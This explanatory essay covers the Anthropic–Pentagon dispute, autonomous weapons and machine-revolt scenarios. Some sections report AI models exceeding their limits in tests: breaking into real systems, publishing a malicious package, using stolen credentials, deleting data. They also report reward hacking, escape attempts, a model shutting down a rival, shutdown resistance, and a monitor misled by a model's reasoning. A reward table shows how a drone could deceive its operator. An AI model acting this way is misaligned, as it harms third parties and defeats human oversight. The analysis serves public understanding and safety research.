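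The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law targets hostile or deceptive conduct, and that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor for openly enforcing lawful limits. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that this reading could even cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

The courts disagree on why the Pentagon acted. A memo Michael wrote on 2 March gives some support to both courts' views. He wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin was also judging a wider set of actions, including the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no legal basis.

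The two courts' rulings concern retaliation, procedure and the meaning of "supply chain risk". Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, or whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and the D.C. Circuit did not order Anthropic to change its terms.

In early December 2026, Lin's ruling still blocked one designation, but the other remained in force. Michael could therefore say, after a ruling by Lin, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation still in force bars Claude from Pentagon work, including work by contractors, but not from the rest of the government. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for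 "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. The full court does not appear to have answered yet. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

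### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and pays for the armed forces, and courts can punish soldiers who break the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused them of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, a company that thinks a lawful weapon is too dangerous should try to persuade Congress to ban it. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war into its contracts, a commander could face different limits for each piece of software.

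Anthropic's objection also leaves open who would decide that AI had become reliable enough. Anthropic would decide under its own terms, but the Pentagon has a good claim to make that decision because it is responsible for winning wars, can run its own tests of Claude, and knows more about combat than Anthropic does.

The practical fear is that a supplier's limits could endanger troops in combat. Suppose a base's defences rely on Claude and drones arrive faster than officers can approve shots. Automatic fire might be lawful and the only way to save the people on the base, but the contract would forbid it or the model might refuse. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception. Officers could not rely on such a call with only seconds to respond. Michael also said an Anthropic executive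 had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei assured the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object to it.

Software limits can also block work that nobody meant to forbid, and in battle such a refusal could be fatal. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the commercial version, which has stricter safeguards than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

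Outside supporters make a similar argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it. Trump's June memorandum on AI adopted this position, requiring contract clauses that prevent any company from blocking or disabling an AI system used for national security, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

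### The case for letting a supplier set limits

Anthropic's first answer is that declining to sell something is not a veto. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. This argument is weaker once the armed forces depend on a product. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and could not have replaced it overnight during a war.

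The fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle was unfounded. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version. They could point out that no test covers every situation, and that a model trained to refuse an order could do so without Anthropic intervening.

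At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. This is a reasonable ground for wanting a supplier the Pentagon trusts, and also for not letting such a model choose whom to kill. Testers who cannot rule out a hidden refusal also cannot rule out the model mistaking a cattle lorry for a rocket launcher.

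An "all lawful uses" clause also protects people only as much as the law does. No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. A product may also be unable to do safely what the law allows. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its limits on knowing how its models behave and fail, much as an engine maker knows the altitude at which its engine may cut out. Engine makers usually warn customers and let them take the risk, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid the use. But much of the risk from an unreliable weapon falls on civilians, who have no say in the contract.

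The Pentagon's argument about democratic control is a strong reason to buy from another supplier but a much weaker one for treating Anthropic as a security threat, particularly since other government agencies kept working with the company on Mythos, a model that can find and fix software flaws. The D.C. Circuit accepted that ending the contract might not be enough, because Claude was embedded in many systems and the Pentagon wanted a "clean break". Still, the label puts pressure on other suppliers. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It later listed its shares in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, but a small defence contractor might not survive a similar ban.

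### What other AI companies agreed to

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government banned Anthropic. In an internal memo that later became public, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater".

OpenAI's published limits look at least as strict as Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles from July, under which OpenAI's contracts prohibit using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", for mass domestic surveillance or for "high-stakes automated decisions".

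It is unclear how these limits fit with Hegseth's order that every contract allow any lawful use. If the limits prohibit only what American law and Pentagon policy already prohibit, they add little, because the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its review. If they go further, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had rejected from Anthropic. Which is true depends on the contract's exact wording and on who interprets it. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the deadline that more than 100 Google workers had asked for limits like Anthropic's on the military use of the company's Gemini models.

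One company's refusal will not prevent fully autonomous weapons while its competitors are willing to supply them. Many such weapons, apparently including Russia's V2U drone, do not need a large language model. A refusal by every leading AI company would have much more effect, but the complaint about unelected executives would then be strongest. OpenAI says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. A law passed by Congress would bind the Pentagon and every American supplier, and voters could hold the legislators responsible.

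## The Terminator scenario and what a machine revolt would require

Anthropic's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current AI is too unreliable to control them. Many people have a worse fear, that a machine will turn on the people in charge of it. For about a day in June 2023, it looked as if a drone had done this in a US Air Force simulation.

### The drone that killed its operator

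The story came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May. In the society's original summary, quoted by Willison (2023), an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human gave the final "go" or "no-go". Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it treated each no-go as interference and attacked the operator. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton added that after the drone was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

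None of this happened. South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator* reports that, after the talk made the news, Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the "simulation" was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek as saying the service had run no such simulation. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force might have run, but the only source for the story had withdrawn it. Hamilton still called the scenario a "plausible outcome" and said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that.

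### Why a reward can turn an operator into an obstacle

The problem Hamilton described is real. Engineers often train software by *reinforcement learning*, in which the software tries different actions, a program awards points for the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more frequent. This requires no anger or wish for freedom. If the software earns points only for destroyed targets, an operator's "no" lowers its score just as a faulty engine would.

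Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites on one flight, and its operator forbids attacks on four of them because houses are nearby. The drone attacks unless it receives a "no". The table gives its score for five ways of behaving under four scoring rules, with the best score for each rule in bold. Destroying the tower or flying behind a hill uses flight time, so the drone reaches fewer than ten sites. Sending misleading pictures gets the operator's approval for only one of the four forbidden sites.

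| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | 10 points per site | Also −1,000 for killing the operator | Also −1,000 for destroying the tower | 10 points per approved site, nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every "no" | 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator | 10 | **100** | −900 | −900 | 0 |
| Destroys the radio tower | 9 | 90 | **90** | −910 | 0 |
| Flies behind a hill, out of radio range | 8 | 80 | 80 | **80** | 0 |
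| Sends pictures that leave out some of the houses | 7 | 70 | 70 | 70 | **70** |

Each penalty stops one kind of behaviour but leaves a different one scoring highest. Awarding points only for approved sites is a better rule, because the drone needs a living operator to approve them. But the drone earns the same points however it obtains approval, so misleading the operator now scores highest. Obedience would score highest only if the designers had thought of every alternative.

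Killing its operator could help Hamilton's drone only because the drone could fire without a "go". If a weapon physically cannot fire without fresh approval, killing the operator does not help it unless it can forge that approval.

Another remedy, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues analysed in 2017, is to make the software uncertain about what people want. Suppose the drone's software gives a site a 60 per cent chance of being a real target and a 40 per cent chance of being a house. Attacking a real target scores 10 points, and attacking a house loses 50. Attacking without asking scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14 on average. Asking an operator who can tell the difference scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the operator stops any attack on a house. The software therefore scores highest by leaving the decision to the operator.

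The software loses its incentive to ask the operator when it calculates a 100 per cent chance that the target is real. Attacking then scores 10, while asking an operator who wrongly refuses one request in ten scores 9. If the calculation is wrong, the software would have no reason to ask in the cases where asking matters most.

The recognition software in today's attack drones could not do what the drone in Hamilton's story does, because it has no model of an operator or a radio tower. General-purpose AI agents are more capable, since they can write code and plan a sequence of actions. When such a system earns its points through a loophole instead of doing the task, researchers call it *reward hacking*. Anthropic has found this problem in its own training.

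@IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese account of a post by Anthropic, reports that more than 10 per cent of the company's training environments had exploitable rewards, broken tasks or wrong settings. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, that model tried to escape its test environment, attacked internal and outside systems, and altered its own reward function. It had not shown comparable behaviour before this training. Anthropic says reward hacking is not the only cause. Still, this experiment actually took place, and it supports Hamilton's point that a badly chosen reward can lead to attacks nobody asked for.

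### Break-ins during tests

AI systems have also done harm outside simulations. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which versions of Claude broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve hidden information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

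In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and needed an email address to register. It tried to pay for a phone number by using credentials for payment services and finding cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model then used to enter a real security company's database.

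The model's written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation throughout. To test this, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the systems were real, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

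Anthropic describes the two recurring faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other models and no attempt to evade oversight. The instructions never listed which systems were off limits. On this evidence, the incidents are closer to the case of Hamilton's drone, which pursued a narrow task regardless of the harm, than to a revolt.

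Anthropic has an obvious interest in that reading, and it has already withdrawn a milder one. When it disclosed three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it accepted that it should not have inferred what a model believed from what the model wrote. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic's complaint about a letter to Congress that blamed the misconfiguration instead of "misaligned goals". The company later walked the letter back.

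The misconfiguration and the models' behaviour both contributed to the four break-ins. Closing the connection would have prevented them all, and so would the models stopping when they found signs of real systems. A configuration mistake cannot explain a further case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

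Anthropic later built a replica of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The company also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the original incident. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed it because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A human supervisor who relied on the same reasoning might have made the same mistake.

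In other experiments, some language models have resisted attempts to shut them down.

### What a revolt would need

In *Terminator 2* (1991), the United States gives a computer network called Skynet control of its nuclear weapons and takes people out of the decision to use them. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off. It responds by launching missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States.

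For a revolt like this, machines would need an aim that conflicts with their operators' wishes, the ability to plan, access to many weapons, and a way to survive without people to supply and repair them. AI systems in late 2026 have considerable planning ability and some such aims, but little access to weapons and almost no ability to survive without people.

The known conflicts between what AI systems pursue and what people want are narrow. During the break-ins, the models put finishing an exercise ahead of avoiding harm to strangers. @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which several Claude agents competed for resources and Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival. It also reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in its models (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) from "very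 low" in February to "low" in August. No public evidence shows that any AI system has a lasting aim of its own to attack people.

Such an aim could be hard to detect. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or training in good behaviour. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions, which makes the criticism more credible. However, the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and did not investigate the models themselves.

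Planning ability is much further along. The break-ins took 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, and Mythos 5 got around several obstacles without human help. But it did not have to hide from anyone, whereas machines planning a revolt would have to prepare in secret while people watched for signs of it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined a small version of that problem inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Companies could leave the exercise without public notice, so the findings may make the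 industry look somewhat better than it is.

AI models that can make long-term plans mostly lack access to weapons. Their military work is mostly helping staff with analysis and target lists, and people still order the strikes. The software that steers attack drones does not make long-term plans, but software that commanded large groups of drones would combine such planning with control of weapons. A model might also gain access to weapons by hacking, though military networks are usually harder to enter than the systems in the four incidents. A drone like the Russian V2U apparently has no equipment for receiving an operator's commands, so an AI system could not give it new orders either. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, although their statement is not a treaty.

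Surviving without people is the requirement that machines are furthest from meeting. A small quadcopter flies for perhaps half an hour, and then someone has to charge it and fit a new explosive. An AI model needs data centres, electricity and replacement chips, and robots cannot run the mines, factories and power stations that provide them.

However, a dangerous AI system might not need full independence, because it could get people to work for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Mythos 5, for example, tried to obtain money to buy a phone number it needed. A short revolt could also kill a great many people. Skynet's first attack used only missiles that people had already built, fuelled and aimed.

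A revolt like the one in the film is therefore not feasible in late 2026. It would become more plausible if governments connected planning systems to large numbers of weapons, a decision people can anticipate. Progress in robotics matters less than the film suggests, because an attack with existing weapons could come long before machines could maintain themselves.

### Escalation at machine speed

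Machines could also start or widen a war without any aim of their own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, even if the AI is far below superhuman intelligence.

Suppose two countries guard their border with automatic guns and missiles, and each system answers every shot with two. One of the radars produces a false track, like the "ghost tracks" that troubled Patriot crews, and its system fires once. The other side replies with two shots, the first with four, and so on. If each reply takes three seconds, the tenth comes after 30 seconds, with 1,024 shots. This happens even though both systems work as designed and the two governments want peace. An officer who needs a minute to find out what is happening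 will be too late to prevent it.

Restraint by one side would help even without an agreement. If the second country's system only matches the number of shots it receives, the tenth reply is 32 shots instead of 1,024. If either system stops after two replies and waits for a person, the exchange ends there, unless the other side attacks again. But a real attacker could exploit the pause.

Financial markets have already had a similar spiral. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to push American share prices down sharply within minutes. The main futures contract began to recover after an exchange's software automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. Paul Scharre has called the military equivalent a "flash war". An exchange can pause trading for everyone, but two enemies would have to agree on a pause in advance or each build one into their own systems. Stanislav Petrov had a few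 minutes to doubt his satellite warning in 1983, but he would not have had them if the response had been automatic.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models behave in a crisis by having them lead simulated countries that could negotiate, arm themselves or attack. All five escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

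In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever surrendered or gave in completely. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

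The 95 per cent figure does not predict what would happen in a real crisis. The scenarios began with hostile nuclear powers and offered nuclear strikes as moves in a game with no lives at stake. The models Payne tested are also no longer the newest. No people played the same games, so the study cannot show that the models were more warlike than human players. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, and found considerable agreement but significant differences in particular choices.

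No government is publicly known to let a language model decide on nuclear strikes. A more likely danger is that leaders or their staff ask a model for advice. The effect of the deadline is worrying here because people with little time are also less able to check the advice. If both sides used similar models, each might get the same advice to strike first.

### Whether error and misuse are likelier than revolt

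The record so far strongly suggests that people are a likelier source of harm than a machine revolt. The strike on the Minab school killed more than 150 people, and Russian drone pilots have deliberately killed civilians around Kherson for more than two years. No machine revolt is known to have killed anyone. Human error and misuse need no new technology, while two of the four requirements for a revolt are still unmet. Over the next few years, error and misuse will almost certainly kill more people than a revolt will.

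Human error and machine revolt are hard to compare because the categories overlap. Suppose a drone trained under the first scoring rule in the table killed its operator. One investigator could blame the engineers who chose the rule, and another could call it a small revolt. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests could be described in the same two ways. If every machine failure counts as human error because people built the machine, then error is more likely than revolt by definition, which gives no information about where the danger lies. The claim that error is more likely is worth debating only if "error" means something narrower, such as a crew misreading a radar or a planner using an old record.

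The lack of past revolts is also weak evidence about the future. If the chance of a revolt were 1 in 100 every year, ten years without one would still happen about 90 per cent of the time. Earlier AI systems could not have carried one out, whatever their aims, so their record is little evidence of how more capable systems would behave.

METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which are growing quickly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July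 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

More capable models do not necessarily behave worse. In the replica of the PyPI incident, the newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. That is encouraging, but they took those actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this shows for real situations.

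Even if error and misuse remain likelier, they may not be the greater danger. One way to compare a common harm with a rare catastrophe is to multiply the yearly chance by the number of deaths, which gives the expected deaths per year. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

| Source of harm | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error and misuse | Certain | 5,000 | 5,000 |
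| Machine revolt | 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Machine revolt | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Machine revolt | 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 100 |

If the annual chance of a machine revolt were 1 in 10,000, a century would pass without one about 99 per cent of the time, but the expected deaths would still be twice those from error and misuse. The expected deaths would be equal if the chance were 1 in 20,000. Nobody can measure the chance of a revolt well enough to say whether it is above or below that figure.

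Critics of such calculations object that anyone can make an imagined catastrophe outweigh a real problem by choosing a large enough number of deaths. This is a good reason not to treat the 10,000 as a forecast, but it does not justify ignoring revolt as unlikely, since that judgment also depends on a guess about the probability. Better evidence would come from checking, for example, whether armed forces are connecting planning systems to weapons and how often models act against instructions in tests.

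Expected deaths also do not show where an extra hour of work would save the most lives. Connecting two American intelligence databases would probably have saved the children in Minab, while nobody knows how much a given safety measure would reduce the chance of a revolt. Some measures help against both human error and a machine revolt. Properly isolating a test environment guards against the testers' mistakes as well as a model's misbehaviour, and records of how a weapon selected its targets could reveal carelessness by the crew or a fault in the machine.

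### Films and public opinion

Hamilton's story probably spread so quickly because it resembled a film plot that readers already knew. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the influence of such films in a survey experiment with Americans, published in 2018. People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Prompting respondents to think about popular culture before asking for their views had no clear effect overall. The link with watching films does not prove that films changed anyone's mind, because people who already distrust armed machines may enjoy such films more.

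People also oppose these weapons for reasons unrelated to a revolt. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Two-thirds of the opponents said that allowing machines to kill would cross a moral line, and about half said the weapons would be unaccountable.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers a wider range of military AI, using an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States in January 2026. Respondents rated three lethal and three non-lethal uses. Each group included one use in which AI advised people, one in which it acted with a human in the loop and one in which it acted autonomously. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased.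 Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries.

Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions explained much less about people's views of the other uses. The best predictor of support across all six uses was whether a person thought AI was generally beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Jungherr and his co-authors suggest that everyday experience of AI may matter more than fear of killer robots. Their survey shows which attitudes are correlated, but it can't establish causation. It also took place before the Minab strike and before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public, so opinion may have changed since.

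People who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let armed forces use it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Some of these people may have reasoned that if the technology is dangerous, their own country needs it.
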